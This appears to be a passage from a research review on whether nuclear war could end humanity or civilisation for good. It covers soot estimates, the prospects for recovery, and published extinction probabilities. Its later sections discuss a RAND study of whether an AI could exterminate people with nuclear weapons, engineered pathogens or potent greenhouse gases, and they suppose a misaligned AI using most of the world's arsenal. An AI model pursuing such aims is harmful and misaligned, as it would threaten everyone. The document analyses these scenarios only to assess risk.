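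The amount of fuel in the world's towns and cities limits how much soot urban fires could produce, however many weapons were used. Under the rule used by Toon and colleagues, 8 billion people account for 88 billion tonnes of burnable material, and a million square kilometres of built-up land add another 8 billion. If all of it burned, about 1,500 Tg of soot would remain after early rain, a tenth of the amount in the Bardeen simulation but several times the 350 Tg of Kaiho and Oshima. This figure is probably too high, since the rule assumes that people in poor countries own as much burnable material as people in rich ones. The figure excludes forests, which make far less soot per tonne.

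Near-term growth would be more modest. Doubling the deployed arsenals would bring them to about 8,000 warheads, slightly more than the Federation of American Scientists thinks full loading would allow. They could then make 200 to 270 Tg of smoke, according to the two methods in the table of warheads. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, has warned that a new nuclear arms race may be starting.

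Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, replied to a post by Jeffrey Ladish in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020). He agreed that today's arsenals are very unlikely to cause extinction directly, but argued that an arms race could produce far more weapons, which could make extinction in an all-out war much more likely.

Shulman's case is mainly about cost. The United States was spending over $700 billion a year on its armed forces, about a thirtieth of its economy, compared with about a tenth at the height of the Cold War. He supposed that the United States and China each raised military spending to a tenth of their economies and spent half of it on nuclear weapons. At $50 to 100 million per intercontinental missile, he calculated that each country could produce more than 20,000 missiles a year. With several warheads on each missile, the total could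 reach millions of warheads over a decade or so.

The arithmetic is roughly right. A tenth of a $21 trillion economy is $2.1 trillion, and half of that would buy between 10,500 and 21,000 missiles a year. In ten years, one country could build 105,000 to 210,000 missiles, so the total would reach millions only if both countries built at the higher rate or put many warheads on each missile. Shulman expects mass production to lower the price, and says AI and robotics could raise the numbers by orders of magnitude if they greatly increased economic growth.

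An arsenal of that size would mean that smoke was no longer the only way to reach people everywhere. About 700,000 warheads of 300 kilotons would be enough to cover all habitable land with blast and fire. Shulman also points out that states could design warheads to produce much more radiation, and that other weapons of mass destruction would probably be used in the same war.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a state would build so many warheads. Even at the height of the Cold War, the two superpowers stopped far short of a million, and each additional weapon does less to deter an enemy that already expects to lose its cities. Still, Shulman shows that a rich enough world could afford an arsenal large enough to threaten the species, so today's upper bound may not be permanent.

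## Could a nuclear war end civilisation for good without ending the species?

Humanity could survive a nuclear war and still lose most of its future if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. Permanent collapse looks unlikely, because even in the worst modelled nuclear winter more than a billion people would have food, and they would still have crops, tools, books and the metal in ruined cities. But nobody has ever seen a worldwide collapse, so the case for recovery relies on much smaller disasters and on guesses about how long rebuilding would take.

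### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

Bostrom described three ways humanity could lose its potential without going extinct. In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches the most advanced technology possible, because civilisation collapses for good, stops progressing, or keeps collapsing and recovering. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches that technology but lives in permanently bad conditions. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches that technology with good prospects but later destroys them. A nuclear war would lead most directly to permanent stagnation.

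This definition measures a disaster mainly by how much of humanity's future it destroys, rather than by the number of deaths. Wiblin and Harris cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. By similar reasoning, a war that killed 99 percent of people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, while a much less deadly war would be one if it left humanity permanently poor and powerless.

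The reasoning depends on which futures count as desirable. Someone who thought a world of farming villages was as good as an industrial one would not regard a permanent return to farming villages as a catastrophe. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, asks researchers to state moral and empirical assumptions like these openly.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treats unrecoverable collapse as one of the main forms of existential catastrophe. He defines collapse as a world without writing, cities or law, and notes that no continent has ever fallen that far. Because European civilisation survived the Black Death, he thinks a worldwide collapse would require more than half the people in every region to die.

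The worst modelled famine would not meet that condition, since Australia could still feed its people. But unlike a nuclear war, the Black Death left buildings, fields and the climate undamaged, so a war might cause a collapse with fewer deaths than Ord suggests. Industry and world trade could also fail long before people lost writing and law, and survivors of that milder collapse would have much less to rebuild.

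### Lost knowledge and skills

People can lose a skill even when examples of it are all around them. Rodriguez gives several cases in a draft on recovery. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and posted it two years later, warning that parts were probably wrong. People on one island in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations, so they could not leave. Builders mostly lost the art of making concrete until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing.

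She describes two ways this could slow recovery after a war. Most pupils end up a little worse than their teachers, and a small population has few pupils who do better, so skills can decline with each generation. Farmers who grow barely enough to eat also can't risk a harvest on an untested method, which may keep them from learning to grow more.

Unlike the islanders, survivors could read about how things used to work. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Books rot in damp places but can last for centuries in dry ones. About 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, though many of those libraries must be in the wetter parts.

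After watching the first nuclear test in 1945, James Conant, the president of Harvard, worried that a nuclear war could end civilisation. He asked the university's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the most important books and burying copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes. They dropped the plan, partly to avoid a public panic and partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive.

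Books are a poor substitute for practice in skills such as surgery, but among a billion survivors, many would already have these skills and could teach them. Lost knowledge would be a much greater danger if only a few thousand people survived, or if several generations grew up without schools.

### Coal and metal already used up

Britain industrialised by burning coal that was easy to reach, and people have since used up much of the world's most accessible coal. The philosopher William MacAskill raises this problem in *What We Owe the Future*. According to A Happier World's video summary of his chapter on collapse, survivors might find renewable energy hard to recreate at first and would probably need coal. If little accessible coal remained, 80 million survivors would struggle to industrialise. MacAskill sees this as an extra reason to stop burning coal now.

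Ord replies that abandoned mines would make the remaining coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century. Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle open-pit mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tonnes in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. The coal is close enough to the surface that survivors would not need deep shafts, but without the explosives and enormous machines used in modern pits, they would extract it far more slowly. Australia, one of the places most likely to keep functioning, also has large open-pit coal mines.

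Charcoal could replace some of the coal. If a hectare of managed woodland grows 3 tonnes of dry wood a year, and turning it into charcoal loses half the energy, replacing Britain's 50 million tonnes of coal in 1850 would take about 460,000 square kilometres of woodland. That is roughly twice the area of Great Britain but only about 1 percent of the world's forests. An early industrial economy could therefore run on charcoal if it had enough land and labour.

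Reaching modern living standards would be harder. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, according to Rodriguez. She mentions a traditional windmill that produced just over 50,000 after researchers fitted it with a generator, which is enough for little more than one person. Survivors would therefore eventually need large dams, modern wind turbines or something better. The shortage of coal looks more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it.

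Metal is less of a problem because much of what people have mined is now above ground. Survivors could melt down scrap from cities instead of smelting ore. Salvaged parts would also save time. The first precise metal screw took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but someone who found one in a ruined workshop could use it to cut more. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

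Some chemicals would be harder to make than they once were, including sulphuric acid, which is important for making fertiliser. People have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, but that would require more chemistry.

### A damaged climate

The nuclear winter itself would be too short to prevent recovery, because most of the cooling in the 150 Tg simulations was over within about fifteen years.

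Global warming could last far longer. After extreme warming, temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Rodriguez became more pessimistic about recovery after writing her draft, mainly because such warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Farming began only after the last ice age ended, about 11,700 years ago, and the leading explanation is that domesticating crops required a stable, mild climate.

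A war that destroyed industry would also end most greenhouse gas emissions, which limits the danger that warming would prevent recovery. *Extinction of the human species* cites a model in which low clouds break up and add 8 °C of warming once carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million. The level is now about 430, and a collapse this century would probably keep it far below 1,300. Warming would be a greater obstacle if the war came after many more decades of high emissions, but even then some regions would probably remain suitable for crops.

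### Lasting war and tyranny

Survivors might have everything they needed to rebuild, but fighting or oppression could stop them from using it. A reader of Rodriguez's draft worried that ruthless competition would kill the same kind of people everywhere, including those most inclined to read books and rebuild. If so, many separate groups of survivors would help less than it seems.

Conquest may have interrupted economic growth in China. Under the Northern Song dynasty, between 960 and 1127, the Chinese had movable type, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, and their iron production rose sharply. Rodriguez reports that some historians see this as the beginning of an industrial revolution, which stalled when the Song dynasty fell in the thirteenth century. Even if they are right, the conquest did not prevent industrialisation permanently, because the world industrialised about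 five centuries later.

A tyranny that blocked progress for ever would have to control the whole world, or a freer society elsewhere could overtake it. Rodriguez similarly argues that survivors who blamed technology for the war could ban it worldwide only if every group agreed or was forced to comply. Worldwide coercion takes advanced weapons and surveillance that a collapsed civilisation would not have, so permanent tyranny is a greater danger after recovery than before it.

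### How far history supports recovery

People in several isolated regions invented farming within a few thousand years of one another, which suggests that it did not depend on a rare accident. But people in the Near East took around 2,000 years to get from early attempts to established farming, according to a review cited in Jehn's (2024) essay on recovery from collapse. Survivors of a war would start with domesticated crops, and many would already be farmers.

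Industry is a harder case because the industrial revolution happened only once. British methods spread around the world so quickly that no other country had time to industrialise independently, so we can't tell from this single case whether industrialisation needs a rare combination of conditions. Historians disagree about whether Rome or Song China came close. Some think a large enough market was sufficient, others add plentiful natural resources, and others also require unusual institutions and a culture of innovation. Survivors would at least know that steam engines and electric motors work.

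History also offers examples of recovery from mass death. The first three examples in the table are from A Happier World, and the estimate for the Americas is from *Extinction of the human species*.

| Event | Loss | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 14th century | a quarter to a half of Europeans; about a tenth of the world's population | Europe's population recovered within two centuries |
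| Fall of Rome, 5th century | most of a city that had once had a million people | the city passed its old peak in the 1930s, about 1,400 years later |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | about 140,000 people; 90 percent of buildings at least partly destroyed | some trains ran within days; the population recovered within a decade |
| Epidemics in the Americas after 1492 | about 90 percent of the indigenous population | Europeans conquered most of the continents; the Aztec and Inca states never returned |

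Jehn describes a study of past population declines in which most took 100 to 500 years to reverse and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had suffered more frequent declines tended to recover faster. Jehn infers that modern civilisation might recover slowly, because it has little experience of this kind of collapse.

These cases suggest that societies can recover from regional disasters, but most of these societies could draw on people, goods or ideas from places that had not collapsed. Hiroshima, for example, could draw on the rest of Japan and, later, a growing world economy. No known collapse has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population, according to A Happier World, whereas the worst modelled famine would leave 80 percent without food. A population can also recover its numbers without regaining its former level of technology or government.

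The historical evidence for recovery is therefore much stronger if at least one region keeps a working government and some industry. This makes Australia and New Zealand important for recovery as well as for human survival. If every region collapsed, the main precedent for recovery would be the original rise of civilisation, which took thousands of years.

### Why a thousand-year recovery need not be permanent

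To estimate how long recovery might take, Rodriguez considers a severe case in which survivors lose both industry and farming. She expects them to regain farming quickly in a stable climate, so most of the recovery time would fall between the return of farming and industrialisation.

She treats industrialisation as a chance event that is equally likely in any year. If the average wait after farming begins is *m* years, the probability that a society industrialises within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). Her central case sets *m* at 10,000 years, about as long as it took the first time. The probability is then 5 percent after 500 years and 95 percent after 30,000 years. Her pessimistic case assumes that Britain was lucky and sets *m* at about 90,000 years.

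She then estimates how much faster or slower the second attempt would be:

| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All factors multiplied together | about 3 to 90 times |

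This reduces the central wait of 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700, and the pessimistic wait to between 1,000 and 33,000.

Most of the gain in speed comes from institutions and values, a factor that Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the second attempt would be between 0.5 and 9 times as fast as the first, and the central estimate of the wait would be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Readers might reasonably choose different numbers, and one who commented on the draft thought recovery would be much quicker than Rodriguez expected. Her estimate also assumes a severe starting point, so it is a poor guide to a war that leaves Australia with schools and power stations.

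Even 33,000 years is short compared with the roughly one billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. A collapse that lasted a thousand years would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but under Bostrom's definition it would be an existential catastrophe only if something prevented the recovery or permanently worsened what followed.

### A second disaster before recovery

The longer recovery takes, the more time there is for another disaster to end it. If the yearly probability of such a disaster is *h*, the chance of avoiding one for *T* years is e^(−*hT*). The table uses two values of *h*. The first is 1 in 870,000, an upper estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The second is 1 in 10,000, an arbitrary figure for a more dangerous world.

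| Length of recovery | Chance of avoiding disaster at 1 in 870,000 a year | Chance at 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 90% |
| 10,000 years | 98.9% | 37% |
| 100,000 years | 89% | 0.005% |

Natural disasters alone would therefore be unlikely to stop even a very slow recovery. But the lower risk estimate may be too optimistic. *Extinction of the human species* reports researcher Seth Baum's objection that it ignores how natural threats could interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. The review itself concludes that a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue that a civilisation's vulnerability and its exposure to hazards may contribute more to collapse than the hazards themselves.

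A small population would be especially vulnerable to a second disaster. In her earlier work on extinction, Rodriguez left out second catastrophes unrelated to the collapse, so her reassuring conclusion does not cover them. The billion or more people in the famine model would be much less vulnerable, especially if they lived on several continents.

Civilisation could also recover and collapse again. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggests that some kinds of complexity make societies fragile, and that this fragility could be inevitable. If civilisation had a 95 percent chance of recovering from each collapse, it would have about a 60 percent chance of recovering from ten in a row and an 8 percent chance of recovering from fifty. Unless the odds improved or the collapses stopped, one would almost certainly be permanent eventually.

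The fossil fuel argument is stronger in this case because every recovery that relies on coal leaves less for the next, though survivors can reuse most scrap metal. Rodriguez thinks the remaining resources might be enough for one or a few recoveries, but is much less sure about many. But the study of past population declines suggests that people who had rebuilt once might be better at doing it again.

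### Recovery on a worse course

A nuclear war could also do permanent harm even if civilisation recovered all its technology. In a comment on the A Happier World video, the researcher Haydn Belfield summarised his chapter in the book *How Worlds Collapse*. He considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely but does not rule it out. He thinks the ethical and political systems that would dominate the recovered world matter more, because they could be much worse for future progress than today's.

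Coefficient Giving, an American grant-making organisation, defines global catastrophic risks to include events that could push humanity in a less favourable direction, from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation. On this view, a nuclear war could be a loss for the very distant future even if it would almost certainly not cause extinction.

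International cooperation would probably weaken first. Governments that had just destroyed one another's cities would have little reason to trust each other's promises about weapons or disease control. They would also have less money and fewer experts for arms control and disease control.

The war could also change which institutions have the most influence. A severe nuclear winter would ruin harvests in the United States, Russia and China, so power would pass to countries that stayed out of the war or still had food. Some of these would be democracies, but others might not be. Governments that rationed food and restricted movement to deal with the famine might keep those powers long after it ended. A war that produced too little soot for a severe winter could have similar political effects if it ruined enough of the leading countries.

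An all-out war might also lead states to release biological weapons while it was destroying the hospitals and laboratories needed to fight an epidemic. *Extinction of the human species* notes that leading states have had large biological weapons programmes and that secret ones are conceivable today. But there is little public evidence about what such programmes might contain, and a disease would spread more slowly if the war had stopped most air travel.

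Even a small change in the long-term course of civilisation could matter more than a small chance of permanent collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that a war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation for good, destroying nearly all the value of the future, and otherwise permanently reduced that value by 2 percent. The expected loss from the 2 percent reduction would be about twenty times the expected loss from collapse.

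It is hard to show that the change would be permanent. Rodriguez points out that some institutions and cultural norms have lasted for centuries or even millennia, and argues that useful ones would therefore help survivors rebuild. Oppressive institutions could last just as long. But over thousands of years, rival states, new ideas and later disasters might undo most of the changes caused by the war.

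The change would not necessarily be for the worse. After the Second World War, governments founded the United Nations, and West Germany and Japan became stable democracies. A nuclear war might make the survivors more determined to prevent another, but the great powers went to war again twenty-one years after the First World War ended, despite its horror.

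## Which estimates do AI risk writers rely on, and what follows from the choice?

Writers who compare AI with nuclear war often want a single estimate of the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Published estimates, converted to the chance of extinction if a nuclear war happens, range from about 1 in 80 to less than 1 in a billion. The dispute between the Rutgers and Los Alamos groups explains only a small part of this gap. Most of it comes from differing guesses about whether anyone would survive a severe nuclear winter.

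### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examine whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that their starting hypothesis was "No scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this a set of simulations, but Vermeer describes a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician analysing each threat in turn.

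The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer gives three reasons why some people would probably survive even if an AI used every warhead. People are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would make less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

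The team found possible counterexamples in the other two threats. It thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be made almost 100 percent lethal, though an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred megatonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. RAND therefore found only carbon dioxide less useful than nuclear war to an AI trying to cause human extinction.

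Vermeer's article gives no soot figure and names no nuclear winter model, so it does not show which research group RAND believed. He does not need to choose between them, because if people would survive with every warhead making as much smoke as possible, they would also survive the milder winter that the Los Alamos team expects. But his argument then depends entirely on people surviving the worst case, and his comparison with the asteroid gives limited reassurance that they would.

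RAND (2024) had already assessed six kinds of catastrophe for the US Department of Homeland Security and judged nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction. The two reports agree, but both come from RAND, so the second adds less support than an outside study would.

A workable scenario would refute the hypothesis, but three people's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists, especially if the attacker is supposed to be cleverer than they are. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to kill everyone. This challenges RAND's reassurance about AI in general, but gives no reason to think the nuclear war itself would kill more people.

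### How much soot a war would really make

RAND considered the worst an AI could do. Other analysts close to the AI risk debate have tried to estimate the soot from a war that states might actually fight, and their average estimates are all below 150 Tg.

Rodriguez's 2019 estimate depends mainly on which targets are hit. She expects a war between the United States and Russia to start with attacks on nuclear forces, using about 1,300 American and 1,100 Russian weapons. Many of these targets lie in cropland and grassland, where she estimates there are 0.03 to 0.55 grams of fuel per square centimetre, compared with 12 in Russian cities and 18 in American ones. Such attacks would produce only about 9 Tg of soot, most of it from Washington, Moscow and cities close to bases.

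The total would be much higher if the attacks spread to cities in general. Rodriguez calculates that such attacks would produce about 49 Tg of soot in Russia and 20 Tg in the United States. She is very unsure whether they would happen, and puts the chance that Russia would attack American cities between 7 and 81 percent. Her overall estimate is 31 Tg, with a 90 percent range of 14 to 68 Tg. She gives an 11 percent chance of more than 50 Tg, which she treats as the threshold for a catastrophic winter.

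All her figures for soot per weapon come from Toon and colleagues (2007). She uses none from Los Alamos, though she warns that the expected harm could shrink substantially if the critics are right. Her total is lower than 150 Tg because she expects different targets, not less smoke from a burning city.

Her first estimate was 20 Tg, with just under a 1 percent chance of exceeding 50 Tg. After readers commented, she corrected three typing errors in the formulas and allowed for bases near large cities and for several weapons hitting the same city. The average rose by about half, but the chance of exceeding 50 Tg rose more than tenfold. Small corrections can therefore matter a great deal to anyone concerned mainly with extinction, because they are interested in the most severe outcomes.

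Rodriguez expected the famine from such a war to kill about 5.5 billion people. She drew the curve linking soot to deaths largely by judgement, because only a few studies had estimated both. Xia's team later found that a similar number of people would be without food after 150 Tg of soot, but only 1.4 to 2.1 billion after 27 to 37 Tg. A writer who quotes only her moderate soot estimate, or only her severe famine estimate, will misrepresent her position.

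Mike Hinge, writing in 2023, expected a full war between Russia and NATO to put 20 to 50 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, from roughly 200 to 750 firestorms. His best guess was 2 to 6 °C of cooling. He accepts the Rutgers group's view of what a firestorm does but doubts that every explosion would start one. To see how much this matters, he applied assumptions from each group to 250 weapons of 100 kilotons, all exploding over separate parts of cities:

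| | Every explosion starts a firestorm | Half do | None do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and burning as Rutgers assumes | 37 Tg | 19.9 Tg | 2.9 Tg |
| Less fuel burned, after Los Alamos | 19.5 Tg | 10.5 Tg | 1.5 Tg |

The middle column is based on the two atomic bombings of 1945, one of which caused a firestorm. Two cases are little evidence for a rate, and modern weapons have larger yields.

The bottom row also understates the gap between the groups. Hinge cuts the soot by a factor of only 1.9 because he uses the Los Alamos total without adjusting it, and that total counts all the burned fuel as soot. With the 2 percent yield that Toon and colleagues assume, the factor would be closer to 90. However, Hinge wrote in 2024 that the Berkeley work on moist plumes had made him more worried about nuclear winter.

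### Averaging two groups that disagree

Stan Pinsent combined the Los Alamos and Rutgers estimates in one model. For 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, his probability distribution for soot runs from 0.0044 Tg, his version of the Los Alamos result, to 5 Tg, the Rutgers figure. The geometric mean of these two values is about 0.15 Tg.

He also assumed that only about 30 percent of explosions would be over cities. In his model, a war involving the United States or Russia with more than 100 explosions has a 20 percent chance of cooling the land by at least 1 °C, and a 1 percent chance of cooling it by at least 4 °C. Even for wars with more than 1,000 explosions, the expected cooling was modest. When he raised the low end of his soot range from 0.0044 to 0.5 Tg, the winters became much more severe. His result therefore depends far more on the soot from each explosion than on the number of explosions.

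The bottom figure is questionable. Pinsent got it by reducing 0.2 Tg, because only some soot reaches the stratosphere. But 0.2 Tg is about 6 percent of the Los Alamos total, so it appears to be the amount that had already reached the stratosphere. The reduction is still reasonable, because the Los Alamos total overstates the amount of soot.

Hinge objected to the averaging. In his view, the two groups disagree about whether firestorms will form, which is a yes-or-no question, so a distribution centred between them gives most weight to amounts that neither group expects. He would estimate the chance of a firestorm and weight the two results by it. He also thought Pinsent should have used the Livermore study. Pinsent replied that he had considered a yes-or-no model but found no fair way to turn the evidence into a probability.

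Vasco Grilo, another analyst, defended the Los Alamos position by citing the team's 2019 firestorm simulation, which suggests that the dispute is about more than whether firestorms form. But that simulation left out moisture, so Hinge's objection is still a serious one.

Grilo (2024), in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, similarly averages adjusted results from Rutgers and Los Alamos for the soot per kiloton. His two figures are about 70 times apart, while Pinsent's are more than 1,000 times apart, so he and Pinsent disagree on what the Los Alamos result is.

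Grilo's calculation averages in the sceptics' estimates. Its median for soot is about an eighth of the Rutgers figure, but its mean is 13 percent higher than the Rutgers figure, because the distribution is so wide that a few very large values pull the mean up. Including the sceptics therefore makes a typical war look milder but does not reduce the expected amount of soot.

### What the published probabilities measure

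The best-known estimate is Ord's in *The Precipice*, which gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war within a hundred years. This includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Shulman considers the estimate too high but gave no number of his own when he said so.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, gave probabilities and debated them in teams. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were alive.

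Many participants thought this threshold would be almost impossible to reach. They mentioned possible survivors on remote islands, in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, and in Antarctica, where about 5,000 people live in summer. One team said extinction would require nuclear powers to try to kill everyone, including their own people, and succeed. States have little reason to do this, but a misaligned AI might, which is a reason not to apply these forecasts unchanged to an AI takeover.

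Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the 2007 simulation of a nuclear winter caused by 150 Tg of soot, has guessed that such a winter would carry a risk of human extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. His guess is useful because it assumes that amount of soot, while the other figures also include the chance of a war and the chance that the war produces much smoke.

To compare the estimates, we need the probability of war. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, Ruhl (2023) combines several forecasts and gets roughly 1 percent a year for a nuclear war of any size. Ruhl also cites a range of 0.1 to 10 percent a year and stresses that nobody really knows. In the last column below, we assume 1 percent a year throughout. The conversion is rough because the forecasters had their own views on how likely war was.

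| Estimate | Event | Period or condition | Probability | Implied chance if there is a nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe through nuclear war | 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 630 |
| Tournament: experts on existential risk | Nuclear war leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 0.70% | 1 in 77 |
| Tournament: nuclear experts | Same | By 2100 | 0.55% | 1 in 100 |
| Tournament: other experts | Same | By 2100 | 0.19% | 1 in 290 |
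| Tournament: superforecasters | Same | By 2100 | 0.074% | 1 in 730 |
| Oman | Human extinction | Given 150 Tg of soot | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Grilo | Human extinction through nuclear war | One year between 2025 and 2050 | 1 in 170 billion | 1 in 1.7 billion |

The tournament figures are medians, and only 13 nuclear experts and 14 experts on existential risk gave answers. The figures also cover the period to 2100, which makes them larger than figures for a shorter period would be. The superforecasters' figure for the period to 2050 is about 0.01 percent.

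### Grilo's one in 170 billion

Grilo's figure is so much lower than the others that it needs a closer look. He begins by multiplying three probabilities:

1. The chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year is 1.31 percent, from a forecast on the prediction website Metaculus.
2. If that happens, the chance that the world can no longer grow enough food for everyone is 4.22 percent.
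3. If the world can't grow enough food for everyone, the chance of human extinction is 1 in a million.

The product is about 1 in 1.8 billion a year. For the second step, Grilo simulated a million wars, varying the number of explosions, the share of them over cities, and the amount of soot. He interpolated between two of the famine results from Xia's team to set a threshold of 84 Tg of soot, below which the world could in principle still feed everyone.

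He then uses deaths in past wars to make a separate estimate of extinction through any war, which is 1 in 16 trillion a year. The geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) is 1 in 170 billion, which is 93 times lower than the first. Averaging in the second estimate is hard to justify, because no past war could have darkened the sky, so the record of past wars is weak evidence about one that could.

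The third step is also weak. Grilo gets 1 in a million from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. One of his readers pointed out that this is the risk to an ordinary species in an ordinary year, not to one whose food supply has just failed. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that only such a famine would make them about as vulnerable. His reply is an analogy rather than evidence. Oman's guess is 10 to 100 times as high, but it is for 150 Tg of soot, which is more than Grilo's threshold.

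Another reader argued that no one should be this confident about something so hard to model. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is at least 1 in 100,000, the overall risk is at least 1 in a million, however small the model's estimate. Grilo said that his 1 in a million for extinction after a food failure already allowed for unknown dangers. But that figure is one of the factors the model multiplies together, so it does not protect the result if the model's structure is wrong. The objection seems right, and Grilo's final number is better read as the output of one model than as a probability anyone should act on.

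Grilo also reasonably objects that the tournament's estimates could easily be far too high. People tend to choose probabilities they are used to handling, and few have a feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. Forecasters who are good at predicting elections have had no chance to learn whether they are also good at predicting extinction.

### Which input matters most

The chance of extinction from nuclear winter, given a war, is a sum over amounts of soot:

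P(extinction | war) = Σ P(soot level | war) × P(extinction | soot level)

The inputs below are illustrative, not taken from any study. The Rutgers-weighted column roughly follows Rodriguez, with a slightly higher chance of a severe winter. In the Los Alamos-weighted column, most wars put little soot into the stratosphere, but there is some chance that the Los Alamos team is wrong. The low column for extinction is close to Oman's guess, and the high column gives a probability a thousand times as high.

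| Soot in the stratosphere | Chance, Rutgers-weighted | Chance, Los Alamos-weighted | Extinction at this level, low | Extinction at this level, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 Tg | 5% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 5–50 Tg | 80% | 9% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50–150 Tg | 14% | 0.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Over 150 Tg | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

With the Rutgers weights and the low extinction figures, for example, the sum is 0.80 × 0.000001 + 0.14 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.0001, or 0.0000032. The annual figures in the next table are these results multiplied by 0.38 percent, Rodriguez's estimate of the yearly chance of a war between the United States and Russia, which Ruhl also reports.

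| Inputs | Extinction, given a war | Extinction, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers-weighted, high | 1 in 310 | 1 in 82,000 |
| Los Alamos-weighted, high | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 940,000 |
| Rutgers-weighted, low | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 82 million |
| Los Alamos-weighted, low | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 940 million |

The result varies by a factor of 11 with the soot weights and by a factor of 1,000 with the extinction column. The thousandfold range is an assumption, but the published estimates differ by even more. Even the highest result is well below the 1 in 100 that the nuclear experts' forecast implies for wars of any size, most of which would be smaller than this one.

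The choice between Rutgers and Los Alamos also matters less because of how the probabilities combine. If someone gives the Rutgers models a probability *w* of being right, the total risk is at least *w* times the risk those models imply. With *w* at 10 percent, siding mostly with Los Alamos can lower the estimate by at most a factor of ten. Lowering it by a factor of a thousand would require being 99.9 percent sure that Rutgers was wrong, and the evidence doesn't support that much confidence in either group. No similar limit applies to the chance of extinction in a severe winter, because no one has modelled it.

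The amount of soot may hardly change the odds of extinction, but it matters much more for the number of deaths. In the famine study, about 21 times as many people go without food after 150 Tg of soot as after 5 Tg. A government deciding how much food to store should therefore care a great deal about the dispute over soot.

With the Rutgers weights, winters with more than 150 Tg happen in only 1 percent of wars but account for almost a third of the extinction risk. These results are hard to apply to AI, because the weights describe wars between states that mostly aim at each other's forces. An AI that aimed to make smoke would not limit itself in that way. If it could use most of the world's weapons, and the Rutgers models were right, only the bottom row would apply, and the chance of extinction would be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10.

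### Ranking AI above nuclear war

Many people who work on existential risk conclude that AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over a century, a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. Grilo puts the annual risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000, about 1.7 million times his figure for nuclear war. He also says the world spends about 35 times as much on reducing nuclear risk as on reducing AI risk, and concludes that donors who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on AI.

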